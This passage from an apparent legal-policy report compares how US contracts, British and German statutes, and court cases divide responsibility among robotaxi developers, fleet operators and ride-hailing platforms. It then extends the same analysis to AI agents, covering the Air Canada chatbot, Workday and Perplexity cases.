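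Avomo is also the local fleet partner for a pilot in Madrid that Uber is planning with WeRide, a Chinese developer (Walford's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026)). A depot contractor can therefore look after cars that run different firms' software. If it trained its staff badly, they could make the same mistake in several fleets, and no single developer would see the pattern.

In the Bay Area, Uber plans to take on much more. Under the contract in Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025), Uber and the fleet companies it designates agreed to buy at least 20,000 Lucid cars over six years. Nuro supplies the driving software but is not Lucid's subcontractor under the contract, so Lucid doesn't take responsibility for Nuro's code as it might for a supplier's brakes. Uber or its partners will handle remote assistance, charging and cleaning, according to *Uber Picks San Francisco for 2026 Robotaxi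 Launch With Lucid and Nuro*, on the aggregator Particle.news. The aggregator's report is weak evidence, and for now Nuro has its own remote assistants, as it told Senator Markey in a letter published with Interiano's.

Nuro holds the permits issued so far. CPUC's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) names Nuro as the carrier for passenger tests with a driver on board. Nuro must have insurance, may not charge for rides and may not transfer the permit without the commission's consent. The cars run on plates that come with Nuro's manufacturer's licence. Before paid service starts, the partners need a DMV deployment permit and a ride-hailing permit (Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*). It isn't clear whether Nuro or Uber will hold the ride-hailing permit.

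That question will soon matter. On 24 November 2026 the partners announced that they had begun tests with nobody in the driver's seat (Moon, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, 2026). They expect to open the service to the public in early 2027 (GeekRadar, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty*, 2026).

Uber is little more than a booking service in Dallas, shares the work of a fleet operator in Austin, and may do nearly all of that work in the Bay Area. A law that made "the ride-hailing company" accountable would treat Uber the same in all three places.

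### Uber's contract with Rivian

The most detailed public contract, Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026), covers cars that aren't on the road yet. Uber committed to buy up to 50,000 robotaxis from Rivian if certain conditions are met, including that the two companies agree on a price for most of them. Rivian is to build both the car and the driving system.

Rivian has to get the permits for its driving system and file the related reports. Uber gets the permits for its ride-hailing service, keeps the cars legally fit to operate, and files any report that isn't Rivian's. This division works only if the two companies agree on which reports are Rivian's. The contract defines NHTSA's standing order by name, so they evidently had crash reports in mind, but the clauses dividing the work refer only to "applicable" reporting obligations.

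Uber would employ or hire the remote operators. In Austin, Waymo was responsible for both the question about the school bus and the agent's wrong answer. Under the Rivian contract, Rivian's software would send such a question and Uber's worker would answer it, so each company could blame the other's part in a mistake.

Uber would have limited power to get the software fixed. It can give feedback and request features, which Rivian must consider, but neither company may direct the other's operations. The power to stop is a little clearer, since both companies can suspend the affected work if a regulator suspends either one's approval. Each city is also supposed to have its own incident response plan, and a good plan would specify who can halt the cars before any regulator acts.

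### An injured passenger's claim

Suppose a passenger books a ride in Dallas through a ride-hailing company. A depot contractor washed the car that morning and left a film of soap on a camera. The developer's software registered the blurred picture but kept driving, and the car hit a stopped truck. The passenger's losses come to $1.5 million. A jury that heard the whole case would divide the blame as follows:

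- Developer, 60% ($900,000), because the software should have refused to drive
- Contractor, 30% ($450,000), because its staff skipped an inspection
- Ride-hailing company, 10% ($150,000), because it had ignored complaints about the depot

One jury probably wouldn't hear the whole case. Uber's American terms send most disputes with riders, including injury claims, to *arbitration*, a private hearing before a neutral person instead of a judge. In 2024 a New Jersey appeals court held that a couple hurt in an Uber had to arbitrate because their daughter had accepted the terms while ordering food on her mother's phone.

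Arbitration can lead to a large award. Uber was left owing $40 million after an arbitration over the death of an abandoned rider, in a case unrelated to robotaxis (Law360's *Tort Report*). The developer and the contractor never signed the rider terms, so a court might not let them use the arbitration clause. If it doesn't, our passenger needs two proceedings, and the arbitrator could clear the ride-hailing company while the jury blames it. Evidence in arbitration also tends to stay private, so the public may never hear about the soap. A cyclist who had never used the app and was hit by the same car could sue all three companies in court.

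Texas divides fault among all the responsible parties, and a claimant who is more than half to blame recovers nothing, according to the law firm Reyes Law. A back-seat passenger is rarely that much at fault. Each defendant normally owes only its own share, but a claimant can collect the full amount from one that is more than 50% responsible, which here is the developer. If the developer is a start-up with only $500,000, however, the passenger gets $500,000 + $450,000 + $150,000 = $1.1 million and loses the other $400,000.

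Insurance may not fill the gap, because liability insurance pays only what the insured company owes. Uber and Lyft carry $1 million in liability cover for accidents with a passenger in the car, according to another law firm, NST Law, though that figure isn't specific to robotaxis. If the ride-hailing company owes a passenger $150,000, its insurer pays $150,000, not the full $1 million.

If the law made the ride-hailing company liable for the full $1.5 million, its first policy would pay $1 million. A second layer of insurance, called excess cover, would pay the remaining $500,000, or the company would pay it directly. The insurers could then seek repayment from the developer and the contractor in the company's place.

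The companies' contracts determine who ultimately bears the loss. In the Rivian agreement, each side gives the other an *indemnity*, a promise to cover its losses, against outsiders' claims "to the extent resulting from" certain causes. Those causes are blacked out in the public copy, so readers can't tell who would pay for a software mistake. A claim over the soapy camera would probably trigger both promises. Claims that do so are "Combination Claims", which a separate clause covers. If the companies still disagreed, they would normally have to take the dispute to their programme managers, then a steering committee with two members from each side, then senior executives, before either could sue.

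Uber could also rely on Rivian's warranty that the cars match Rivian's specifications on delivery. The warranty would help if the camera housing let in water, but less if the software met a flawed specification or a later update introduced the fault.

None of these clauses binds the passenger. Under the agreement, neither company is the other's agent, but a passenger could still argue that Uber appeared to be providing the ride. A court would look at what the app and the car showed the passenger, who never saw the contract. The terms between Uber and Avomo don't appear to be public, so it's impossible to trace responsibilities through the whole chain of contracts.

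### Whom regulators and injured people have chosen

In May 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars that used Avride's driving system. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit objects sticking into the lane. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists Avride as the manufacturer under investigation and mentions Uber only as the platform on which some of the cars run. One person reported a minor injury, but it isn't known whether that person was an Uber passenger (The Autopian).

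Avride responded as if it were the only company involved. In August it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) for 223 vehicles, stating that it "solely owns, operates, and directly controls" the driving system and the cars. It finished installing the main fix on 27 April, nine days before the investigation began. A further update, which warns the operator in the driver's seat of a possible collision, had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August.

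The recall is good evidence that a developer can repair a fault quickly, but weaker evidence that the developer should be the accountable principal. NHTSA regulates vehicles and equipment, so it was always likely to pick the company that made the equipment. By its own account, Avride was also running the fleet, so the agency didn't have to choose between a developer and a separate operator. Others still connected the crashes with Uber, as in the OECD incident monitor's headline *NHTSA Investigates Avride-Uber Robotaxi Crashes in Texas* (2026).

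Austin's school district demanded that Waymo halt operations during school travel hours, although Uber was dispatching the trips. The district could also have asked Uber, if Uber's contract let it stop dispatching Waymos at those hours. Even then, Uber might not have been able to prevent the violation on 12 January, because the Jaguar that passed the bus was empty.

A cyclist in New Jersey who alleges that a robot hit him planned to sue both Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, according to Cortright's *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (2026). Suing both makes sense for someone who can't see the companies' contracts and has a deadline for suing, but we can infer little from it about who will have to pay. No published ruling yet appears to divide liability between a ride-hailing company and a robotaxi developer.

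### Making the ride-hailing company answer

An advantage of holding the ride-hailing company accountable is that the injured passenger already knows who it is. In the soap example, the passenger would make one claim for $1.5 million against a company with money and insurance, and wouldn't have to prove whether the camera or the code was to blame. The ride-hailing company has the contracts and could settle that question afterwards.

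The rule is also supposed to make the company choose its suppliers carefully. Say developer A charges $1.00 a mile and its cars injure two people per million miles, at $100,000 each. Developer B charges $1.10 and injures one person per two million miles. Injuries then cost 20 cents a mile with A and 5 cents with B:

- A: $1.00 + $0.20 = $1.20 a mile
- B: $1.10 + $0.05 = $1.15 a mile

A ride-hailing company that pays for injuries will choose B, the safer system. It would also choose B if the developers had to pay instead, because A would need to charge $1.20 to cover its costs and B $1.15. The argument about suppliers therefore matters mainly when a developer can't pay for the harm it causes. A start-up that expects to go bankrupt after one bad crash can leave the 20 cents for injuries out of its price and look cheaper than it is.

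This is a realistic worry with young companies, and it's a good reason to have a large company answer for them. Uber may also be better than any developer at comparing systems, since it had worked with 18 autonomous vehicle firms by the time the Atlanta service began (Quartz). But it has put money into several of its suppliers. It has invested in Lucid, agreed to invest in Rivian and, with the technology company Nebius, committed up to $375 million to Avride (The Next Web). An investor may be slow to drop a supplier when that supplier's failure would wipe out its investment.

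The rule has a gap when the robotaxi is empty. If it scrapes a parked car on its way back to the depot, no company is serving a customer at the time. The Rivian contract defines when an "Uber Trip" begins, but Rivian blacked out the definition. A law would work better if it held the ride-hailing company accountable from when the robotaxi leaves the depot until it returns.

If Avride's account is right, Uber can fairly call itself only a marketplace in Dallas, but that description doesn't suit a company that owns the cars and employs the remote staff. Uber's lobbying also weakens the claim. Popa's *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (2026) reports that Uber has pressed for rules in Washington, DC, and New Jersey that would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers. A legislature that guarantees Uber that place between the robotaxi and the rider can reasonably hold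 Uber accountable for the rides.

### Making the developer answer

The argument for holding the developer accountable is that only the developer can repair the software. Avride's lane-change fault was in every car running the old release, and Uber could only have stopped booking trips in them. A developer that pays for each crash also has a reason to look for faults before they hurt someone.

In the soap example, the developer could add a check that stops the car from driving with a blurred camera, which would protect passengers from every careless depot. That may well be the cheapest way to prevent the accident. But the developer can't supervise the washing or decide which contractor gets the work. If the developer paid for all the damage, the ride-hailing company would be free to hire the cheapest depot, unless their contract prevented this.

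The passenger would also depend on the developer's finances. If the developer had $500,000 and the law let the passenger claim only from the developer, the passenger would lose $1 million, compared with $400,000 under Texas's existing rules. A legislature could require developers to carry more insurance. The $5 million that California requires would easily cover this claim, though perhaps not several like it in the same year.

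### Joint liability, with the bill divided later

Under *joint liability*, the passenger could collect the full $1.5 million from any responsible company, and that company could recover the others' shares from them. Suppose the ride-hailing company pays the passenger, the developer repays its $900,000 share, and the contractor can repay only $200,000. The ride-hailing company ends up paying $400,000, which is its own $150,000 share plus the $250,000 the contractor can't repay. The passenger would still be paid in full if the law instead split the missing $250,000 between the two solvent companies in proportion to their blame. The developer would then bear about $214,000 of it and the ride-hailing company about $36,000.

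The ride-hailing company chose its partners and can demand proof of insurance before it sends them any work, while the passenger could do neither. That helps justify a rule under which a company with 10% of the blame might pay far more than 10% of the bill, though this can seem harsh. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the contractor, which chose neither the software nor the app and could owe $1.5 million because of soap on a camera. Small depot firms might not be able to buy that much insurance. Making the ride-hailing company and the developer jointly liable, and the contractor liable only for its own share, would protect the passenger without driving those firms out of business.

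Sharing works less well for the other duties, because each company can wait for the other to act. The federal standing order avoids this for crash reports by holding each company responsible. An order to stop should likewise go to both partners, because if it went only to Uber, bookings would end but the developer could keep its empty cars on the road. An order to repair the software has to go to the developer, and an order to inspect the cameras should go to whichever company hired the depot.

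## British and German law: separate duties for developer and operator

British and German statutes make one role responsible for how an autonomous vehicle drives and another for how the fleet runs, although a company like Waymo could presumably fill both. Germany passed its law in 2021, but few vehicles operate under it yet. Most of Britain's rules are not in force. In the United States, when a robotaxi crash involves both a developer and a ride-hailing company, contracts, regulators and juries mostly determine what each is responsible for.

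### The two British roles

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* starts with a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally" with nobody controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. Before authorising any vehicle, the government must issue safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Koopman applied much the same standard to Waymo's record with school buses.

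Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, which has general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to meet that test. The entity is listed in a public register. It will usually be the carmaker or the software developer, because the entity needs to be able to change the code.

A car that needs nobody in the driver's seat also needs a *licensed no-user-in-charge operator*, a company with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The developer is responsible if a car misreads a traffic light, while the operator is responsible if a car sits in a traffic lane because nobody dealt with its request for help. Both companies must be reputable, financially sound and competent.

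The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, recommended the two roles in January 2022. They reasoned that, besides driving, human drivers insure the car, keep it roadworthy, report accidents and get it off the road when it breaks down. A developer can take over the driving but may be badly placed to clear a broken-down car from a street, so the law should make somebody else responsible for the driver's other duties.

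Under the Act, it will be a crime to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it unless a licensed operator oversees the journey. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The owner of a Tesla Cybercab would therefore need a licensed operator even for a private trip. Texas, by contrast, requires no authorization for personal use.

Other cars will drive themselves only part of the time, with a person in the driver's seat. The Act calls this person the *user-in-charge* and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as when it misreads a sign and speeds. The user is still responsible for tolls and parking. They lose their protection if they ignore a demand to take over, or tamper with the system so that it runs where it shouldn't. A driver using Autopilot, like George McGee in Florida, would get no protection, because Autopilot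 requires the driver to watch the road.

### Notices and suspensions

A car commits a *traffic infraction* if it does something that would be an offence, or would bring a penalty charge, with a human in control. The government can then send the authorised entity three kinds of notice:

- a compliance notice, which orders steps to prevent similar infractions
- a redress notice, which orders the company to make up for any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users
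- a monetary penalty notice

The operator can receive the same notices if it breaks the rules of its licence. Regulations will set the maximum penalty, possibly in proportion to a company's turnover. Britain would then avoid the weakness of California's notices, which carry no set penalty.

The authorised entity avoids these notices only if the infraction was "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. A single infraction also gives the government grounds to suspend the vehicle's authorisation, and it can do so immediately if the matter is urgent. In Texas, by contrast, a company that did nothing about a dangerous fault could keep its cars on the road for about a month.

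### Who commits a crime when a company withholds safety information

The government will depend on both companies for information, as California's regulators depended on Cruise. The 2024 Act therefore makes it an offence to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to leave out safety information that a rule or formal notice requires. Ministers call this a "duty of candour", according to the trade publication TaxiPoint. Prosecutors don't have to prove the company meant to mislead.

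| Who can be guilty | When | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The company | It gives false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide what it must | It took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence |
| The person it nominated as responsible for the information | The company gives or withholds information in this way, even if it has a defence | That person took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence |
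| A senior manager | The manager consented to the company's offence or connived in it | None specified |
| Anybody | They destroy, alter or suppress the information to keep it from the government | None specified |

Information counts as relevant to safety if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Incomplete crash reports like Cruise's would probably qualify.

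The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury in the kind of incident that the information would have warned about. Suppose a developer learns in March that its cars sometimes fail to detect people lying in the road, and leaves this out of a required report. In June one of its cars runs over such a person. The developer has committed the more serious offence unless it can prove that by June its omission no longer had a significant effect on the risk. A company can't go to prison, but individuals seem to be at risk of the 14-year maximum because the Act treats them as having committed the company's offence themselves.

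Naming one person in advance should make it harder for lawyers and engineers to each assume that someone else has checked a report. But the Act requires only that this person consent to the nomination, so a company could nominate a junior compliance officer with little power to get facts from the engineers. Regulations could prevent this by setting a minimum rank. The offences also cover only what companies tell the government, so a misleading statement to the press would go unpunished, as Cruise's did.

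### The insurer pays first

An older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, governs compensation in Britain. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for any death, injury or damage to other people's property. The victim has to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to show why it did. The insurer can then recover the money from anybody else who is liable to the victim, such as a developer whose software was defective. The legal scholar James Goudkamp describes this as strict liability for insurers combined with a right to bring secondary claims.

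In Texas, the passenger injured because of a film of soap on a camera received $400,000 less than the full amount owed. Under the British scheme, the taxi's insurer would pay the passenger in full and bear the risk that the developer couldn't repay its share.

The insurer still has to prove the developer liable before it can recover anything. That would rarely be worthwhile for a scraped bumper, so the cost would end up in the fleet operator's premiums. In practice the operator therefore pays first for the cars' errors, and the developer pays only when somebody can afford to pursue a claim against it.

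The operator may also have to repay its insurer if it failed to install a software update it should have known was critical to safety. This gives the operator a reason to install the developer's fixes promptly.

The insurer's duty has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles on a government list. The duty will cover authorised vehicles instead once the relevant part of the 2024 Act takes effect.

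### What is in force in Britain

The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, current to 12 June 2026, marks both company roles, the sanctions, the information offences and the users' immunity as not yet in force. The government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, according to a summary that Carrilho updated in September.

The rules for passenger services have moved faster. On 23 April 2026 the minister Simon Lightwood announced regulations for a new permit (Lightwood (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*). The regulations took effect on 15 May, and a company with the permit can carry passengers without a taxi, private-hire or bus licence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, permits last up to five years and are free for now, and any safety driver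 must hold a taxi or private-hire licence during the pilot period.

*Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes the permits as covering "authorised automated vehicles". No vehicle can be authorised under the Act until the rest of the scheme is in force, but the Act also allows permits for vehicles being trialled.

British local authorities have more say than San Francisco does. Before it permits a service that resembles a taxi, the national government needs the consent of each local authority that licenses taxis in the area. An authority that doesn't reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving reasons, counts as having agreed. The government must also consult any emergency services that the permit is likely to affect substantially.

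For now, the permit holder is the only fleet operator the Act regulates. The Act's civil penalties for breaking permit conditions weren't in force in June either, so the government can control permit holders mainly by changing, suspending or withdrawing their permits. If a British robotaxi company misled the government about a crash today, the new information offences would not apply.

### Germany's keeper, manufacturer and technical supervisor

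The German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The details are in an implementing ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which parliament last amended in May 2026. Together, the Act and the ordinance divide the work among three parties.

The *manufacturer* applies to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for the vehicle's operating permit and must produce a safety concept, a cybersecurity concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The agency can also demand access to the software and algorithms. Such access would have helped American regulators check Cruise's account of why its car pulled over.

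The *keeper* is whoever runs the vehicle on their own account and controls its use. For a robotaxi, this would normally be the fleet operator, even if a leasing company owned the car. The keeper chooses the operating area and gets a local permit for it. It must arrange a short test drive and an inspection every day before service, a full inspection every 90 days, and an official roadworthiness test every six months. The daily inspection covers the sensors, so the keeper would be responsible for the film of soap even if a contractor had washed the car.

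The *technical supervisor* must be a natural person, not a company, who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. Helpers with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade can do some of the work, but they must pass an annual practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. California requires remote assistants to have a driving licence and training. The German ordinance's staffing rules don't limit how many vehicles one supervisor may handle, so a well-qualified supervisor could still be given too many.

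Under German law, an autonomous vehicle that can't continue must stop in a minimal risk condition, turn on its hazard lights and propose manoeuvres to the supervisor. If the supervisor chooses a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out. The supervisor has to investigate why the vehicle stopped before letting it drive on, and document the result. Investigating every stop is sensible for a shuttle that stops twice a day, but it would have made the queue for help even longer for hundreds of robotaxis at dark traffic lights.

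### What the keeper pays

German keepers have long been strictly liable for injury and damage from the operation of their vehicles, and the 2021 law kept this rule for driverless ones. *Force majeure*, an extraordinary outside event, excuses the keeper, but a technical fault generally doesn't, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

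The Road Traffic Act caps this liability. The 2021 law doubled the usual caps for autonomous driving, to €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one incident and €2 million for property damage. If a driverless bus runs into a crowd and injures 25 pedestrians who each lose €600,000, their losses come to €15 million. The cap reduces each payment by a third, to €400,000. To get the rest, the pedestrians would have to prove that somebody was at fault, because ordinary negligence claims have no cap. Paying passengers are better protected, because the €10 million cap rises by €600,000 for each one injured or killed beyond the eighth.

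The technical supervisor is liable only if at fault. German law presumes that a human driver is at fault for a crash unless the driver proves otherwise, but it doesn't presume this of the supervisor. The keeper must also insure the supervisor. This gives the supervisor some financial protection against taking the blame for the whole system, although a prosecutor could still bring criminal charges.

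After paying, the insurer takes over the keeper's claims against others, including the manufacturer. It then has to prove a defect or negligence, which the victim didn't have to do. The research service considers the division of liability between insurers and manufacturers one of the biggest open questions in German law on automated driving. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive may help insurers, because it treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds relevant evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

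German courts have had few chances to apply these rules. Driverless vehicles in Germany run mostly in trials, and EU approval for them is limited to small series of 1,500 vehicles a year.

### A blocked ambulance

Suppose a driverless car meets a row of traffic cones in a narrow street. It stops and requests help, but the remote worker takes nine minutes to answer. Meanwhile, the car blocks an ambulance on its way to a stroke patient, and the delay leaves the patient with worse injuries. One company developed the driving system, and another runs the car and employs the remote worker. The British column of this table assumes that the whole 2024 Act is in force.

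| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the patient | Insurer, if the delay counts as an accident; otherwise anyone the patient can prove negligent | Keeper or its insurer, if the harm counts as arising from the car's operation |
| Faces sanctions for the late answer | Operator, if it broke a licensing requirement | Keeper, through its operating-area permit |
| Faces sanctions for the blocked road | Developer, unless the operator's breach wholly caused it | Manufacturer, through the vehicle's permit |
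| Has to get the car out of the way | Operator | Technical supervisor |
| Repairs the software | Developer | Manufacturer |

The patient may have trouble getting compensation in either country. Lawmakers wrote both laws with collisions in mind, and this car didn't touch anyone. In Britain, an insurer could argue that there was no "accident", and the patient would then have to prove that the operator was negligent. In Germany, a car blocking a road can still be in operation, but a court might decide that a stroke patient on another street is too far removed from the danger. In both countries, the patient would also need medical evidence that the nine minutes made a difference. A British redress notice may not help, because it provides compensation for road users and the patient was at home.

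The British sanctions depend on licensing rules that the government hasn't yet made. Obstructing a road unnecessarily is an offence for a human driver, so the car has probably committed an infraction. If the licensing rules require an answer within one minute, the operator has broken them and can be penalised, and the developer can argue that the operator wholly caused the blockage. If the rules set no time limit or other standard for answering, the operator may have broken nothing, and the developer would have no exception to rely on, however slow the operator's staff were.

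In Germany, the supervisor has a personal duty to assess a proposed manoeuvre as soon as the car signals it. A supervisor who was out getting coffee has probably breached this duty, but one who was dealing with 40 other cars may not be at fault, in which case the problem is the keeper's staffing. The local authority can add conditions to the keeper's permit, and must revoke it if the keeper no longer meets the staffing requirements. The ordinance also requires a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic to be removed immediately, before the investigation.

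The Federal Motor Transport Authority must revoke the vehicle's permit if its operation could impair the safety and flow of traffic. Almost any vehicle would lose its permit if this rule were read literally, so the agency will presumably suspend permits or attach conditions before revoking them.

The developer might also need to change the software so that the car stops where an ambulance can pass. A British compliance notice can order that change and set a deadline. In Germany, the manufacturer needs the agency's approval before using it. Requiring approval would delay useful updates, but it could catch faulty ones, such as the Waymo release that made some cars drive past school buses.

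### When each company blames the other

In both countries, the victim of a collision claims compensation from the insurer, so dividing duties between two companies need not leave the victim waiting while each blames the other. In Texas, by contrast, the passenger in the soap example had to pursue three companies.

Under Britain's sanctions rules, an operator that has broken a licensing requirement gains nothing by proving that the developer's software contributed, because its own breach is enough for a penalty. That proof keeps the developer liable too, because it shows that the operator's breach was not the whole cause. To avoid a penalty, the developer has to show that its software played no part at all. This gives developers a reason to choose operators carefully and to design cars that can cope with an operator that is slow to respond, though it may seem harsh if the software was 5% of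 the problem.

Dividing duties between developer and operator works only if there is an infraction or a breach. If every car in a blackout stops lawfully and the licensing rules don't cover staffing in emergencies, neither company can be held accountable. The regulations therefore need to specify how quickly staff must respond and how many cars may wait at once.

Germany relies more on separate permits. A vehicle needs both the manufacturer's operating permit and the keeper's permit for the area, so the authorities can stop it by acting on either permit, without first deciding which company was to blame. The keeper's duties also depend on the manufacturer's manuals and training, which gives the keeper a reason to insist on getting them.

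British regulations can require the developer and the operator to share information with the government and with other businesses, including insurers. Inspectors appointed under the Act will investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, much as air accident investigators do. They will be able to demand evidence from either company, which should make it harder for one to avoid scrutiny by pointing to the other's logs.

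Neither country's law solves the problem of a developer going out of business. The British government can suspend a vehicle's authorisation if its authorised entity no longer exists, and the German agency must revoke the operating permit if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements. These rules are reasonable because nobody would be left to repair the software, but an operator with good staff and well-maintained cars could suddenly lose its whole fleet. Operators therefore have to check a developer's finances as carefully as its software.

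## Disputes over AI agents built on another company's model

Britain plans to require a licensed operator for every driverless car with nobody in charge of it, but companies can deploy AI agents without such a licence. Courts and companies therefore have to work out afterwards who is responsible when an agent misinforms a customer, rejects a job applicant or deletes somebody's data. As in a robotaxi crash, several firms may have supplied parts of the system.

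### The chain behind an AI agent

Suppose a travel agency's website lets customers book hotels by typing what they want, and a customer asks for one room in Lisbon on 12 June. The site's AI agent misreads an error message on a small hotel's booking page and keeps trying until it has reserved 40 rooms. The hotel turns other guests away and, at €150 a room, loses up to €6,000.

A *model developer*, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trained the AI model. An *agent platform* built the agent around that model and rents it to the travel agency, which is the platform's business customer. The traveller is the end user, and the hotel is an outsider that never agreed to deal with an agent.

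The model only takes in text and images and produces a reply, such as a request to click the "Book" button. The platform's software makes the click and sends the model a picture of the next page, and this repeats until the task ends. The platform therefore decides which buttons the agent can press, how many attempts it gets and whether a person must approve a purchase. The developer's training largely determines whether the model interprets an error message correctly.

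| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to the model and the replies, if it keeps them | The model | The platform's access to the model |
| Agent platform | Each step the agent takes and the result | Tools, limits, instructions and choice of model | One agent or all of them |
| Business customer | Its own customers' sessions, as far as the platform shows them | Which tasks it hands over | Its own use of the agent |
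| End user | The request, the outcome and perhaps some steps | The request and the permissions | Their own task |
| Outside website or person | Whatever reaches them | Their own defences and terms | Visits they can recognise |

The platform is much like a fleet operator, since it deploys many agents, sets their limits and can halt them. Unlike a robotaxi developer, which knows that its software is driving cars, a model developer may supply thousands of platforms without knowing that one of them books hotels. It could cut off that platform's access to the model, but this would also stop all of its agents that were working properly.

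### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

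Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal's interpretation of this argument, which was that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything there. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the answer, since employers are liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers.

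Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which applies when someone carelessly makes a false statement to a person they owe a duty of care, and that person loses money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*. Air Canada said it would comply, which ended the case.

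The decision doesn't bind other courts. It also rested on the company's carelessness, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence in a later case. Nobody seems to have given the tribunal evidence of how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. That suited Moffatt, who could not have afforded an expert for an $812 claim, but it gave the tribunal no reason to consider whether a supplier should pay part of the damages.

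### Workday as the employers' agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. His main theory is *disparate impact*, which holds that a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended it to.

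Federal discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. On 12 July 2024, according to the law firm Seyfarth, the court dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let Mobley argue that it was the employers' agent. *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the court found nothing to show that Workday recruited candidates, but found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. The judge, Rita Lin, distinguished this from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote.

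The court treated Workday the company, not its software, as the agent, so the ruling is consistent with the Restatement's view that a program can't be a legal agent. But it reverses the usual rule that a principal answers for its agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the court read "employer" in the discrimination statutes to include an employer's agents. Workday can therefore be liable itself, and the employers can still be liable too.

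A practical reason to hold the vendor responsible is that it can see disparities across all its customers and correct them for everyone, while each employer sees only its own applicants. If an employer screens 50 applicants under 40 and 50 over 40, and the software advances 15 of the younger group and 12 of the older, the gap could easily be chance. If the same thing happens at 200 employers, the software has advanced 3,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 2,400 of 10,000 older ones, which chance can't plausibly explain.

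The case is still some way from a decision on whether the software discriminates. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which lets other applicants join. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that Mobley's side filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. According to the law firm FMG Law, a ruling that June let the case continue, including the theory that the software might use gaps in employment as a stand-in for disability. Workday has also argued that federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts agree, according to HR Dive. If a higher court accepted that argument, the age claim would fail whether or not Workday was an agent.

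### Amazon, Perplexity and the customer's permission

The AI start-up Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before and after the launch, Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The companies disagreed about whether the assistant needed Amazon's permission when shoppers had already allowed it to use their Amazon accounts.

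In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is under way. The court found that an agent's visits to a website may be illegal once the site has prohibited them, even with the user's permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August without deciding whose permission counted. The law applies only to someone who "accesses" a computer. Judge Milan Smith, in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), wrote that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never connect to Amazon's directly. The assistant couldn't have accessed Amazon's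 computers either, because the law covers persons and the assistant is a tool.

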